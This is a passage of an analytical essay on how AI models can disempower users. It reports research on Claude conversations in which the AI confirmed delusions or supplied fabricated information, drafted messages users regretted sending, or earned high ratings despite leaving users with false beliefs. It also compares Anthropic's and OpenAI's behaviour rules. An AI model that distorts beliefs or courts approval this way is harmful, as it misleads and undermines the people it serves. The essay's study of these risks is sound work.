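They call someone situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't true to their values, or their actions don't fit those values. A transcript rarely shows what a person's values are, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They looked for three kinds:

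- Reality distortion potential is severe when, for instance, the AI confirms a delusion or gives fabricated information.
- Value judgment distortion potential is severe when the user systematically leaves moral judgments to the AI.
- Action distortion potential is severe when the user hands over many decisions and actions in different parts of life.

Claude models rated users' conversations so that people didn't have to read them. On a test set, more than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since a model could rate a mild case as moderate and still be counted as close enough.

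Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential for the other two kinds was less common, but each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000. The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, someone seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% someone had acted against their own values. For example, some users sent messages that the AI had drafted and then wrote things like "it wasn't me". These two figures are probably too low, because people who regret a message don't always tell the chatbot.

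The rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some kind, compared with about 5% of those about healthcare and less than 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of all use.

Programmers may be delegating their reasoning despite the low figure for software, because Sharma and colleagues deliberately don't count deference or lost skills as disempowering in themselves. In their example, someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS is no less empowered. A researcher who let Claude judge every trial in a review would probably not appear in their figures if the judgments were right.

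Users seemed to like many of the conversations that worried the researchers. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were also above average when the user had adopted a false belief, presumably because they hadn't noticed. Ratings were well below average when the user had acted against their own values, since users often mentioned their regret.

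The share of rated conversations with at least moderate potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. New Claude models came out around then, but the researchers couldn't separate their effect from changes in who left ratings or in how willing people were to confide in an AI.

A company that trained a model only to earn a thumbs-up might therefore teach it to encourage some kinds of reliance that people later regret. To check for this, Sharma and colleagues used a preference model, a program that scores answers during training. They had Claude write 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to bring out the problem. Picking the answers that a standard preference model scored highest didn't make disempowering answers much more or less common, so the usual training signal did little to encourage or discourage them.

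### What developers tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules for how their models should behave. Anthropic's are in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which the company uses in training. It says that Claude shouldn't encourage people to rely on it when this isn't in their genuine interest, and that reliance is acceptable if it is the kind people "would endorse on reflection". For example, a user who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, but the situation is different if they have said they want to improve.

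Elsewhere in the constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude, and to respect people's right to reach conclusions through their own reasoning. Anthropic accepts that people depend on sources whose claims they can't check, such as doctors and encyclopedias, as long as the source is reliable and people's trust would change if it weren't. The second condition seems hard to meet, since many of Lee and colleagues' participants who trusted the AI most were the least likely to look for signs that they shouldn't.

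OpenAI sets out its rules in its Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as a formal framework for model behavior. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well models follow it. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced an earlier update, emphasized customizability and "intellectual freedom to explore, debate, and create with AI without arbitrary restrictions", and said that models should help users make their own best decisions.

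OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions in a "chain of command", with OpenAI's own rules first, then those of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. In an example from the first version, released in 2024, a developer sets up a mathematics tutor to give hints and withhold answers. When a student tells it to ignore those instructions and solve the problem, the model keeps helping the student work it out. In October 2025, OpenAI added a rule against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. That rule is about companionship and gives little guidance on users who let the model reason for them.

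### One question under both sets of rules

Suppose someone uploads a paper about a knee surgery trial and asks the assistant to answer with only a yes or no whether the trial was double-blind. The paper describes the trial as double-blind. The patients and the people who measured the results didn't know who had received the real operation, but the surgeons did.

Anthropic wants Claude to consider the person's deeper goal as well as the immediate request. This person probably wants to know how far to trust the result, and a bare "yes" would mislead them. A good answer would say in one sentence who was blinded and who wasn't, perhaps with a supporting quote. It would include some of the reasoning only because the answer is incomplete without it.

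Whether Claude should also show how to judge blinding depends on the person. A reviewer with 200 trials to assess would presumably endorse relying on Claude. A student who had said they were learning to appraise trials might not, so Claude could offer to go through the relevant paragraphs with them before giving its view.

Under the Model Spec, an ordinary ChatGPT user would probably get a similar short answer. But if a medical school built a teaching tool on the same model and told it to give only hints, a student who asked for the answer would still get only hints, much as in the Turkish trial.

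In practice, Anthropic leaves more of the decision to the model's judgment about what a person would want on reflection, while OpenAI leaves more to explicit instructions. Businesses that build on Claude can also restrict what it does. Neither company makes showing a full set of steps the default, so people who want the visible reasoning that Ought had in mind usually have to ask for it or choose a product that provides it.

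Anthropic's test is also hard to apply one conversation at a time. Almost anyone would endorse getting help with a single trial. After getting help with a thousand, the same person might wish they had stayed in practice, but no single conversation would have given Claude a reason to mention that risk.

### Is it paternalistic to insist on the steps?

Critics of rules like these can argue that adults decide every day what to understand and what to leave to others. Someone who asks a pharmacist whether two drugs are safe together doesn't expect a lesson in pharmacology. The sales representative with a quota may have good reasons to save their attention for customers. A developer whose model holds back an answer until the user has worked through the reasoning imposes its own idea of how people should think. The developer may also be wrong about the user, who could be an expert in a hurry.

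Anthropic accepts much of this. It doesn't want Claude to lecture people who haven't asked for guidance, to give them a weaker version of what they wanted without saying why, or to be condescending about their ability to make informed decisions. Sharma and colleagues go further and warn that a well-meaning AI can disempower people by replacing their values with its own.

The best reply is that people can't weigh a loss they don't notice. Claude's users, for instance, gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they had adopted false beliefs. This is a good reason to tell people about the risk and keep the steps easy to access, but a much weaker reason to withhold an answer, because there is little evidence so far that competent adults lose abilities they would want to keep.

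The charge of paternalism is even weaker when the harm would fall on someone else. If doctors get worse at finding adenomas without AI, they put patients at a risk those patients never agreed to. A hospital that makes its doctors practice without AI is protecting those patients, and the same could be said of requiring practice from a reviewer whose conclusions guide treatment. But such a rule might not work, since the Polish endoscopists were already doing nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI when their detection rate fell.
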